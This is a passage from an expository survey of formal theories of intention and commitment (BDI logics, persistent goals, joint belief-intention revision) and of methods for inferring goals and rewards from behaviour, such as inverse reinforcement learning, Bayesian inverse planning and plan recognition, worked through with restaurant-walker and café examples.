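On this theory, commitment is a pattern in an agent's beliefs and choices over time. Her beliefs and choices at noon don't settle whether she is committed at noon, because clause 3 concerns what happens afterwards. Two walkers could have the same beliefs and choices at noon, but if one of them later turns back on a whim at stone −3, only the other had a persistent goal. Unfortunately, the theory can also count a walker as committed because of luck. A walker who would have turned back for a free dessert, but never heard about it, satisfies clause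 3 just as well as one who heard about it and kept going.

Munindar Singh published a critique in 1992, and Creel and colleagues try to answer its three objections. The most serious one is that a persistent goal can guarantee its own success. Suppose a gardener has the persistent goal that it rain on her garden this month:

1. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a goal for ever, so she will drop this one eventually.
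2. She can't drop it until she believes that it has rained or that it won't.
3. Suppose she never comes to believe that it won't. Then she must come to believe that it has rained.
4. Suppose also that she is never wrong when she believes that it has rained. Then it will rain.

She does nothing to bring about rain at any step. Singh also showed that an agent can't intentionally ring an alarm twice in a row, because a persistent goal to have rung it requires believing that one hasn't just done so. And an agent can't pursue two plans at once without knowing in advance exactly how to interleave their steps.

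Creel and colleagues reply that an intended action should come with an intended outcome. The second ring is meant to warn whoever is in earshot now, so it has a different aim from the first. They assume that agents don't put off acting forever. They also distinguish two strengths of intention. An agent weakly intends an outcome if she has a persistent goal to have brought it about by some action of her own. She strongly intends it if there is also a particular plan that she believes is about to succeed. Weak intention allows her to intend something before working out how to do it, but a log-lifter who doubts his strength has only the weak intention, even while he is trying to lift the log.

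### Belief, goal and intention trees

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) represents intention more directly, as a third basic attitude. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, but the paper's logic replaces desires with goals, which are chosen desires that don't conflict with each other.

In their logic, a possible world is a tree with a single past and a branching future. Several trees represent the agent's uncertainty about the facts, and the branches within each tree represent what she could do. The walker's belief trees include a branch to the left restaurant, one to the right restaurant and one on which she stands still all afternoon. Her goal trees leave out standing still, because she wants lunch. If she has settled on the left restaurant, her intention trees leave out the right-hand branch as well. Another walker could have the same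 belief and goal trees but intention trees with only the right-hand branch.

Rao and Georgeff require every belief tree to contain a goal tree, and every goal tree to contain an intention tree. An agent who intends to reach a summit must therefore have reaching it as a goal and believe that reaching it is possible, meaning that she reaches it on at least one branch of every belief tree. She doesn't have to believe that she will take that branch, so the Strong Belief Thesis does not hold in their logic. Other axioms require her to believe that she has the intentions she has, to attempt any simple action she intends to do now, and to give up every intention eventually.

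Whether the doubtful log-lifter can intend to lift the log depends on how a modeller represents his doubt. The logic has separate branches for an action's success and failure, so the modeller can give each of his belief trees one branch where he lifts the log and another where he fails. Lifting is then an option, and he can intend it. The modeller can instead represent him as unsure how heavy the log is. One of his belief trees is then a world with no branch where he lifts it, and he can't intend to. Since the logic has no credences, a single such tree rules out the intention, however unlikely he thinks that world is.

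Unlike Cohen and Levesque's, the logic also doesn't require an agent to have as a goal whatever she believes is inevitable. Cohen and Levesque draw an agent's chosen futures entirely from the futures she thinks possible. If the sun rises in all of those, it also rises in all the futures she chooses, so she has the sunrise as a goal.

The same difference matters for side effects. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. If her chosen futures all come from those she thinks possible, then every one that contains the filling also contains the pain. Cohen and Levesque argue that she still doesn't intend the pain, because she might drop it as a goal if she stopped believing that the filling will hurt. Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't help with a patient who will always believe it. In their own logic, she can have extra goal and intention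 trees that match none of her belief trees. The filling can be painless in one of these, so she need not intend the pain. She can still act on her belief about the pain, for instance by bringing a painkiller.

This allows the right answer but doesn't explain it. Nothing in the trees makes the filling the end and the pain the side effect, so a modeller could equally well describe a patient who intends both. The logic also omits means-end coherence. Suppose a traveller intends to go to New York and believes that she will get there only if she buys a ticket. Her belief has the same form as the patient's (if one thing happens, so does the other), so the logic doesn't require her to intend to buy the ticket.

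Rao and Georgeff mention a stronger version of their axioms, on which an agent has an intention exactly when she believes she has it. This version would rule out the case that blocked Setiya's derivation, in which a traveller wrongly thinks she has decided to buy the ticket. But it would do so by stipulation, without showing that her mistake is irrational.

### How long to keep an intention

Because intentions are basic in this logic, Rao and Georgeff can add different rules for keeping them. They define three kinds of commitment.

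| Commitment | She keeps the intention until | If the left restaurant closes for the day | If she loses her appetite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | she believes she has achieved it | She can't accept the news | She goes anyway |
| Single-minded | she believes she has achieved it, or no longer believes it is an option | She gives up | She goes anyway |
| Open-minded | she believes she has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal | She gives up | She can give up |

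The blindly committed walker can't accept that the restaurant has closed because, in this logic, anyone who intends to do something also believes it is still possible. She also has to give up every intention eventually, and she can give this one up only by coming to believe that she has eaten there. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded. If its beliefs are always true, it will actually succeed.

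This resembles the gardener's guaranteed rain, and Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the proof doesn't use the axiom connecting intentions to actions. They then prove the more useful result that a single-minded agent will come to believe she has succeeded if she does only what she intends and, after each action, still holds the beliefs she expected to hold.

An agent can also combine the rules. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent who is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. She can change her aims, but once she has chosen how to pursue one, she doesn't reconsider that choice.

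The logic doesn't determine which kind of commitment serves an agent best. David Kinny and Georgeff studied this in 1991 by simulating agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear at random. The agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They varied how fast the holes came and went, how long planning took, and how much of a plan the agent carried out before planning again. A cautious agent replanned after every step, a bold agent finished its whole plan first, and others fell in between. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score available.

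Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly. If a hole is ten steps away and planning takes as long as two steps, a bold agent that plans once gets there in the time of 12 steps. A cautious agent that replans before every step needs 30, and most of its replanning only confirms the route. Cautious agents did better when holes came and went quickly and planning took little time, because bold agents kept walking towards holes that had vanished and ignored new ones nearby. Bold agents improved if they replanned when they noticed that their hole had gone, which is close to single-minded commitment. They improved further if they also replanned when a nearer hole appeared.

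In these simulations, commitment is useful because thinking uses resources. This helps to explain why an ordinary Markov decision process does not include commitment, since the model leaves out the resources the agent would need to work out the optimal policy.

### Revising beliefs and intentions together

A persistent goal that something happen "later" does not specify when the agent will act. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* illustrates the problem with Bobby, a household robot. Someone asks Bobby to buy ingredients and have dinner ready by seven. Bobby puts off the shopping until the last possible moment, has to wait at an open bridge and finds the shop closed.

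The paper develops Yoav Shoham's 2009 proposal to treat an agent's beliefs and intentions like a database that has to stay consistent as new entries arrive. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham turned this proposal into a logic of joint revision in 2010, and Icard and Pacuit also co-wrote the later paper.

In the later version, an intention is an action paired with a time, such as buying food at time 0. The agent's strong beliefs concern what is possible or inevitable, whatever it decides to do. Its weak beliefs are everything that follows from the strong ones, assuming it does what it intends. Suppose Bobby has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment, but not both. If it intends to buy food and then cook, it weakly believes that it will cook and that it won't buy the equipment. It can build further plans on those beliefs, as Alonso says people do when they rely on succeeding.

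The logic treats an action's effects differently from its preconditions. If Bobby intends to buy food, it weakly believes that it will have food afterwards. It doesn't have to believe that it has enough money, but it can't believe that it has too little. More generally, an agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent if it thinks there is a possible course of action in which it does everything it intends and the preconditions are met. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* describes this requirement as weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence, because the agent can decide on the means later.

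Revision happens in two stages:

1. When Bobby learns something new, it revises its strong beliefs by the standard rules for belief revision, without looking at its intentions. This rules out wishful thinking, because intending to buy food can never count as evidence that Bobby can afford it.
2. It then revises its intentions to fit its beliefs. If a new intention is achievable by itself, Bobby adopts it, even at the expense of older ones. If the new intention fits with all the old ones, Bobby keeps them all. Otherwise it drops only as many as it needs to, and it never adds intentions that nobody gave it.

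Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook it at time 2, and someone tells it to buy cleaning equipment at time 1. It can afford the equipment if it buys nothing else, so it adopts the new intention and drops the intention to buy food. If it can't cook without that food, it drops the intention to cook too. It then loses its weak belief that there will be dinner, along with any plans that depended on that belief. When dropping either of two old intentions would restore coherence, these rules don't determine which one to drop.

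The model includes no desires, which can have strange results. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, but can't afford both unless it robs a bank at time 1. The two intentions are coherent because some possible course of action includes both. Bobby therefore ends up weakly believing that it will rob the bank, however much it would like to avoid doing so.

Bobby's strong beliefs alone don't reveal what it intends, since they are the same whether it has settled on food or on equipment. Its weak beliefs include every intended action, but they also include the robbery, which it doesn't intend. So even an observer with a complete list of what Bobby thinks it will do couldn't tell from that list alone which actions it intends. The logic also can't represent the forgetful cyclist, because an agent in this model weakly believes that it will carry out all its intentions.

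### Securing the outcome another way

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention without adding a separate state for it. They use causal models, in which variables and equations describe how actions and events affect one another. Probabilities over these models represent the agent's beliefs, and utilities represent its desires. Under their definition, an agent intended the action it performed if it had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility.

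To find out which outcomes the agent was trying to affect, they ask what it would have done if those outcomes had been guaranteed whatever it did. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail, and he doesn't care about Sibella either way. If the bomb is certain to kill both and brings a 10 percent chance of jail, planting it has an expected utility of 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80.

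If Rufus were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth 100 to Louis, so he would no longer plant the bomb. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth 0, so he would still plant it. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, but not whether Sibella does.

Now suppose Louis gains 50 from each death. If only one death were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 50, still less than 80. Under a test that considers each death separately, he would therefore intend neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his motive if all of them were guaranteed. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intends to affect each of them.

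This definition gives the usual answer about Bratman's bombers. If the children were going to die anyway, Terror Bomber would have no need to bomb the school, while Strategic Bomber would still want to destroy the munitions plant. The definition also explains why the two men differ, which Rao and Georgeff's trees do not. The difference comes from what each outcome contributes to the agent's utility.

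However, the answer can depend on which alternatives the modeller considers. A philanthropist can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He picks the first, which is worth 8. If the five schools were secured anyway, he could switch to the second programme and get 5 + 5 − 1, or 9. If only the four clinics were secured, the first programme would still be best. The test therefore implies that he intends to affect the schools but not the clinics.

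That result seems wrong, and it changes if the only alternative is to do nothing. Securing the schools alone would then leave him with 5 and securing the clinics alone with 4, so only securing both would remove his motive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the set of alternatives and give principled grounds for the choice, such as what people normally do. But two observers who agree about the philanthropist's beliefs, desires and actions could still disagree about what he intends if they compare his choice with different alternatives.

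In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues applied a similar test to an agent's policy and used it to infer the intentions of AI systems from their behaviour.

These causal definitions cover the intention with which someone acts, but not being settled on something in advance. The walker values going left and going right equally, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that she intended to go left whether she had decided to or merely drifted that way. A man who intends to post his bills tomorrow hasn't yet done anything to which an observer could apply the test.

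## How do inverse reinforcement learning and related methods infer goals?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention assumes the observer already knows the agent's utilities. Usually an observer has to work these out from what the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that maximises reward.

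### Rewards that would make the behaviour optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the simplest case, the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and the agent's whole policy. The algorithm returns every reward function for which that policy is optimal.

The calculation relies on a fact about Markov decision processes. A policy is optimal if the agent could never gain by taking one different step and then going back to the policy. Each possible different step therefore gives the observer an inequality that the rewards must satisfy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write Ng and Russell's theorem like this. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R exactly when, for every action *a*,

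(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>*a*</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, and γ is the discount factor. P<sub>π</sub> gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and P<sub>*a*</sub> gives the same chances if the agent takes action *a*. (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state by following the policy. Multiplying this by P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>*a*</sub> compares the states the policy leads to with those that action *a* leads to.

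Suppose the walker between two restaurants gets a reward of *x* for reaching the left door, *y* for reaching the right door, and nothing anywhere else. Suppose also that her policy is to go left from every stone, even stone 9, which is next to the right door. From there, the right door is one step away and worth 0.9*y*, while the left door is 19 steps away and worth 0.9<sup>19</sup>*x*. Going left is optimal only if 0.9<sup>19</sup>*x* is at least 0.9*y*, so *y* can be at most about 0.15 times *x*.

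Observers seldom know what someone would do from every stone, so Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from a limited number of observed paths. An observer learns much less from a single walk from the midpoint to the left door than from the whole policy. If neither lunch has a negative value, that walk is optimal whenever *x* is at least as large as *y*.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies every inequality, so Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit. They chose the reward that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. If both lunches must have values between 0 and 1, this rule assigns 1 to the left lunch and 0 to the right. Those values are wrong for a walker who likes both restaurants equally and simply had to pick one.

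Later researchers avoided relying on a single guess at the expert's reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's by the expert's own standards, even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combined prior knowledge about the rewards with the expert's actions to calculate a probability distribution over reward functions.

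### From the best route to the likely ones

Real drivers don't always take the best route, and one careless turn can make the true reward function fail Ng and Russell's inequalities. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave every route some probability. The observer supplies recorded routes and a list of features for each stretch of road, such as the type of road and the number of lanes. The algorithm returns a weight for each feature, and works roughly as follows when actions have predictable results:

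1. Start with a guess at the weights, and calculate the total reward of each possible route from its features.
2. Give each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.
3. Compare how often each feature occurs in the recorded routes with how often these probabilities predict it should.
4. Raise the weights of features that occur more often than predicted, lower the weights of those that occur less often, and repeat until the two match.

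Many sets of probabilities would produce a match. The exponential rule gives the set with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over the routes as evenly as possible while still producing a match.

Only two direct walks matter for the walker, and they are equally long. If she goes left on half of all days, the method gives the two lunches equal values. If she goes left on 731 days out of 1,000, it values the left lunch one unit above the right one, because e<sup>1</sup>/(e<sup>1</sup> + 1) is 0.731. The method can estimate how strongly she prefers the left restaurant only by assuming a particular link between rewards and choices.

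In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues trained a model on over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers. They used it to infer a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly driven route.

The taxi model separates a driver's lasting preferences about roads from the destination of a single trip. A driver heading for the airport needn't like airports, and she stops heading there once the trip is over. This makes the destination closer to an intention than the road preferences are. But IRL itself infers only a reward function. If the walker chooses between the two lunches by tossing a coin each morning and keeps to the result, IRL can infer at most that she likes them equally.

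### Which restaurant is she heading for?

Bayesian inverse planning starts with a list of goals the agent might have, and calculates how probable each is given what she has done so far. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used it to model how people interpret movement. Their method requires a map, a cost for each move, a prior probability for each goal, and a number β for how reliably the agent picks the best action. It then applies Bayes' rule:

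P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The observer computes the first factor on the right by solving the agent's planning problem once for each goal. The agent is Boltzmann-rational, so she chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value.

Suppose the value of a step is the negative of the distance remaining after it, and β is 1. The walker is on stone 0, and the observer initially considers the two restaurants equally likely destinations.

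1. If her goal is the left restaurant, a step left leaves nine steps to go and has value −9. A step right leaves eleven and has value −11.
2. She therefore steps left with probability e<sup>−9</sup>/(e<sup>−9</sup> + e<sup>−11</sup>), which is 0.88.
3. If her goal is the right restaurant, the values swap, and she steps left with probability 0.12.
4. She steps left. The probability that her goal is the left restaurant is now 0.88 × 0.5 / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5), or 0.88.
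5. She steps left again. Each step left multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so they are now about 55 to 1, and the probability is 0.98.

These figures depend heavily on β. An observer who thinks she is much more erratic, and so sets β at 0.1, gives the left restaurant a probability of only 0.86 after nine steps, when she is almost at the door.

A goal in this method is mathematically a reward function, since each move carries a penalty until the agent reaches the goal. It therefore resembles a desire, but it is more like an intention in that the method allows the walker only one goal at a time, even though she wants both lunches equally. The list of goals has no entry for "hasn't decided yet", so the observer assigns a probability of 0.88 to one lunch after a single step towards it, even if the walker took that step without deciding where to go.

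Baker and colleagues' simplest model also assumes that the agent keeps the same goal until she achieves it. Rao and Georgeff call this blind commitment. An observer who uses this model therefore assumes the agent's commitment rather than inferring it from her walk.

### When she turns round

Suppose the walker takes three steps to the left and then two to the right, ending on stone −1. If the observer assumes her goal can't change, the two steps to the right cancel two of the steps to the left, and he still gives the left restaurant a probability of 0.88. He has to treat the steps to the right as mistakes.

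Now suppose a second observer allows a 10 percent chance, before each step after the first, that she has switched her goal from one restaurant to the other. After her three steps left, he gives the left restaurant a probability of 0.98. Her first step back to the right lowers this to 0.51 and her second to 0.12, so he gives the right restaurant 0.88. The two observers have seen the same five steps and agree about the street and about how she chooses, but they disagree about how long she keeps a goal.

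Baker and colleagues tested which assumption people make. They compared models in which the agent has one fixed goal, can switch goals, or may have a subgoal to reach before her final goal. They also included a simple heuristic that infers the agent's goal only from the direction of her latest move.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of "aliens" moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In the most useful animations, a wall with a gap in it stood in the alien's way. Sometimes the alien went round the wall, although going through the gap would have been a quicker way to B. Its next few moves fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered the detour. The heuristic did not predict this difference. When the alien then turned towards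 B, people changed their minds at once, while the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The models without goal switching had to give the same answer for every point on a path, but people's answers varied from point to point.

The third experiment, with 23 people, was about subgoals. Viewers saw the alien take up to four paths to the same marked goal. They rated whether, from a new starting point, it would go straight to the goal or detour through a particular square. If it had gone out of its way to pass through that square from several starting points, people expected it to do so again. They didn't expect a detour when an obstacle explained the earlier bends in its path.

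The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings.

| Model | Goal judged during the path | Goal judged afterwards | New path predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Switching goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic does almost as well as the switching model in the first column because most of the paths pointed clearly to one goal. The switching model is weak in the third column because an observer who explains a detour as a change of mind has no reason to expect the same detour again.

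The model that best matched people's ratings varied across experiments, but in each one it also gave the paths the highest probability. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the type of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen.

These correlations measure agreement with human viewers, not accuracy, because the aliens had no real goals. The setting also affected how much goal-switching people assumed. The best fit had a 0.25 chance of a change of goal after each move in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. At the second rate, an agent would change her goal after most moves, so she would hardly be settled on any goal. Baker and colleagues say that the second task itself may have encouraged people to see changes of goal, and its instructions did say that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

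The switching model represents a goal's persistence with one fixed number, so a walker is as likely to drop the left restaurant for no reason as after reading that it has closed. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal, by contrast, she can give it up only for certain reasons. A modeller could make the chance of switching depend on what the walker has just learned, but that would add a theory of commitment to the model.

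### Using a planner to recognise goals

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) showed that an observer can calculate goal probabilities with ordinary planning software, even after seeing only part of what the agent did. The method needs a description of the possible actions and their costs, a list of goals with prior probabilities, and the observations. For each goal, the planner runs twice, once to find the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and once to find the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If the plan that includes them has the lower cost, the observed actions are evidence for that goal.

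For example, suppose a colleague sees a woman walk past a fountain after leaving her office. She could be going to a café or a library. The quickest way to the café takes 10 minutes past the fountain and 12 if she avoids it. The quickest way to the library takes 14 minutes past the fountain and 10 if she avoids it. With Boltzmann choice at strength 1, she passes the fountain with probability 0.88 if she is going to the café and 0.02 if she is going to the library. If the two destinations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she is going to the café is now 0.98. The colleague can calculate this by running the planner four times, once for each travel time, without seeing the rest of her route.

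The method assumes that actions have predictable effects and, as Ramírez and Geffner state, that both agent and observer have complete information. So it can't represent a woman who goes past the fountain because she wrongly believes that the other street is closed. A year later, they extended it to agents with incomplete information, using a planner that calculates the value of acting from each belief state. This takes much more computation.

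Like the simplest version of inverse planning, the method explains all the observations with one goal. In the example, it leaves out the possibility that she set off for the library and changed her mind at the fountain.

### Letting a language model choose the variables

All these methods depend on a person to decide in advance which goals are possible and whether to include beliefs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, gave that job to a large language model. The input is a description of what someone did and a question about her mind, and the output is a probability for each answer. The method has these steps:

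1. The language model extracts the person's actions and circumstances from the description.
2. It proposes which mental variables matter at the latest moment, such as a goal or a belief, and suggests a few possible values for each.
3. It estimates the probabilities that connect them. For instance, it estimates how likely the walker is to turn back if she wants lunch and believes that the left restaurant has closed.
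4. The program combines these estimates by Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program tries adding another variable. If that doesn't help enough, it also takes an earlier moment into account.

The program keeps a variable in the model if it reduces uncertainty by more than a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one answer is certain. Suppose the question has two possible answers, and adding a belief raises the probability of the likelier one from 0.7 to 0.95. The entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.20, so the program keeps the belief if the penalty is below 0.41.

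When Zhang and colleagues published the method, it had the best results on several tests of reasoning about other minds. But its rule for adding variables rewards confident answers, even wrong ones. The variables also come from existing models of decision-making, so they include beliefs and goals but no separate state of being settled on a goal. The language model can describe goals in ordinary words, so it could generate "she has decided on the left restaurant and won't reconsider", but the program would treat this as one more possible goal. It would have no general rule for distinguishing such a goal from a preference and would depend on the language model's estimates to do so.

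Some of this research uses "intention" to mean something other than a commitment. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had language models play a word game in which one of six players is secretly the spy, and treated each player's role as the intention to infer. But the game assigns the roles without telling players which one they have, so a role isn't something a player has settled on.

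### Learning beliefs, desires and goals from paths

Another approach trains a neural network on examples of behaviour, so researchers don't have to specify how agents plan. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced an early example, ToMnet, in 2018. It summarises an agent's past behaviour as a list of numbers and uses them to predict what the agent will do next. Those numbers may well carry information about beliefs and desires, but nobody can identify which ones represent a particular belief.

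In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) presented a network with separate parts for beliefs, desires and goals. They trained it on simulated pedestrians who each walk to one of 24 places, such as cafés, classrooms and gyms. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences among the places and may falsely believe that some are closed.

For each trip, the simulator picks a type of activity at random, in line with the pedestrian's preferences. It then picks a place of that type that the pedestrian believes is open and generates a fairly direct path there. Two pedestrians with the same beliefs and preferences can therefore set off for different places. In this simulation, beliefs and desires limit the goal without determining it, as they do for the walker choosing between two equally good restaurants.

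The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten past trips. It also uses five recent trips to estimate beliefs, because someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it is closed. Its goal predictor receives only these estimates and a summary of the current path so far. During training, the simulator also gives the network the pedestrian's true beliefs, preferences and goals, which no observer of real people would have.

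After seeing half of a path, the network picked the right destination out of 24 about 36 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a Bayesian inverse-planning method. With the whole path, it was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for inverse planning. Inverse planning has an advantage here because it assumes that pedestrians take nearly the shortest path, as the simulated ones do.

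When Doering and colleagues then removed the preferences from the network, its predictions became much worse. Removing the beliefs instead left its accuracy within one percentage point of the full network's. They explain that each pedestrian believes at most five of the 24 places are closed, so false beliefs rarely change where anyone goes.

With the full network, an observer can change the estimate "she believes the library is open" to "closed" and see how the prediction changes. Removing the beliefs makes this test impossible because the reduced network has no such estimate to change, a loss that the accuracy figures don't reflect.

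The full network's predictions respond fairly weakly to changes in belief. When Doering and colleagues marked a pedestrian's destination as closed, the predicted probability of going there fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences with a strong preference for another activity had a much larger effect, raising the probability of the matching places by about 34 points for familiar pedestrians. After an edit, the network's top prediction matched what the simulated pedestrian would actually have done in 6 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the type of edit and the setting.

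It is also unclear whether separating the parts improves prediction. Doering and colleagues compared the network with one trained the same way, except that its goal predictor didn't have to go through explicit beliefs and preferences. On familiar pedestrians with new combinations of false beliefs, the structured network did better, with 52 percent against 44 for whole paths. In a separate check with five training runs of each network, the comparison network did better, with 25 percent against 20.

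The results for beliefs suggest caution about leaving commitments out of a model just because it predicts well without them. An observer could predict where a walker will have lunch on nearly every undisturbed trip without knowing how firmly she has settled on a restaurant, but would need to know this to predict whether a free dessert would make her turn back. Doering and colleagues describe a pedestrian's destination as the place she has committed to reaching, and use "goal" and "intention" interchangeably. But their network can't show how firmly a pedestrian is committed, because every simulated pedestrian keeps one destination for the whole trip, so the training examples contain no differences in commitment.

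## If beliefs are known, does behaviour determine what the agent wants?

An observer who sees only a few of someone's walks may misjudge her because he has too little data. To find the most that behaviour can reveal, suppose he has all possible data. He knows how the agent thinks the world works, including the chance of each result of each action, and how steeply she discounts the future. He also knows her whole policy, which is how often she would take each action in each state. The only thing he doesn't know is her reward function.

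Even this observer usually can't work out the reward function, and several theorems say exactly how much he can recover.

### Three reasons why rewards stay ambiguous

Amin and Singh identify three sources of the ambiguity. One is that a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, fits every policy, so observing behaviour cannot rule it out.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, like switching from dollars to cents, or adding the same number to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. Amin and Singh deal with this by rescaling rewards so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

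*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out that adding a constant to the rewards is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long she goes on collecting them. Suppose the walker between two restaurants gets an extra 1 for every step, and her rewards stop when she reaches a door. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking up and down forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, while lunch is worth only 2 even if she is one step away, so she would never eat.

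The third source is a real difference in what agents want. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze takes a shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x goes that way. These two kinds of agent can behave identically in one maze and differently in another. In a maze with different walls, for instance, the second kind might go to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, while the first kind wouldn't.

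### A formula for every reward that fits

Amin and Singh's agents never make mistakes, but most methods for inferring rewards allow for some randomness in the agent's choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents who take better actions more often but take every action sometimes. Formally, these agents maximise their reward plus a bonus, scaled by a number λ, for keeping their choices varied. When λ is large, they choose almost at random, and as λ approaches 0, they become perfect maximisers.

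Cao and colleagues proved that every reward function that fits such an agent's policy π has the form

r(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + v(*s*) − γE[v(*s*′)]

Here r(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and π(*a*|*s*) is how often the agent takes that action there. The logarithm is 0 for an action she always takes and falls as the action becomes rarer. The value v(*s*) is the total reward she expects from state *s* onwards, including the bonus. The last term is the value she expects in the next state, *s*′, multiplied by the discount factor γ.

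How often an agent takes an action shows the action's total value relative to the other actions in the same state. To find the action's immediate reward, an observer has to subtract the part of that value that comes from future states. But the policy doesn't reveal v, the value the agent assigns to each state, so v can be any function of the state. For each choice of v, exactly one reward function produces both that v and the observed policy.

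Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves ten free numbers, one for each state.

Suppose a woman spends her afternoons in two cafés, and every hour she either stays where she is or moves to the other. She stays 80 percent of the time when she is in the left café and 50 percent of the time when she is in the right one. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, infinitely many reward functions fit this behaviour, and the table gives two of them.

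| Action | How often | Reward if v is 0 in both cafés | Reward if v is 2 on the left and 0 on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Cross from the left | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.39 |
| Stay on the right | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Cross from the right | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.69 |

The last column can be checked like this:

1. If she stays on the left, she gets 0.78 now and will be in a café worth 2 next hour. With the discount that is worth 1, so staying is worth 1.78.
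2. If she crosses from the left, she gets 0.39 and will be in a café worth 0, so crossing is worth 0.39.
3. She therefore stays with probability e<sup>1.78</sup>/(e<sup>1.78</sup> + e<sup>0.39</sup>), which is 0.8.
4. On the right, staying is worth −0.69. Crossing is worth −1.69 + 1, which is also −0.69, so she does each half the time.
5. The value of being in a café is the logarithm of the sum in step 3, which is 2 on the left. The same calculation gives log(0.5 + 0.5), or 0, on the right. Both match the values assumed at the start.

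When v is 0, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a trivial estimate, because it fits any behaviour perfectly by rewarding people for whatever they usually do. A woman with this reward function doesn't care which café she will be in next, while one with the rewards in the last column prefers the left café and dislikes crossing the street. The two women behave identically every afternoon, even though in ordinary terms they want different things.

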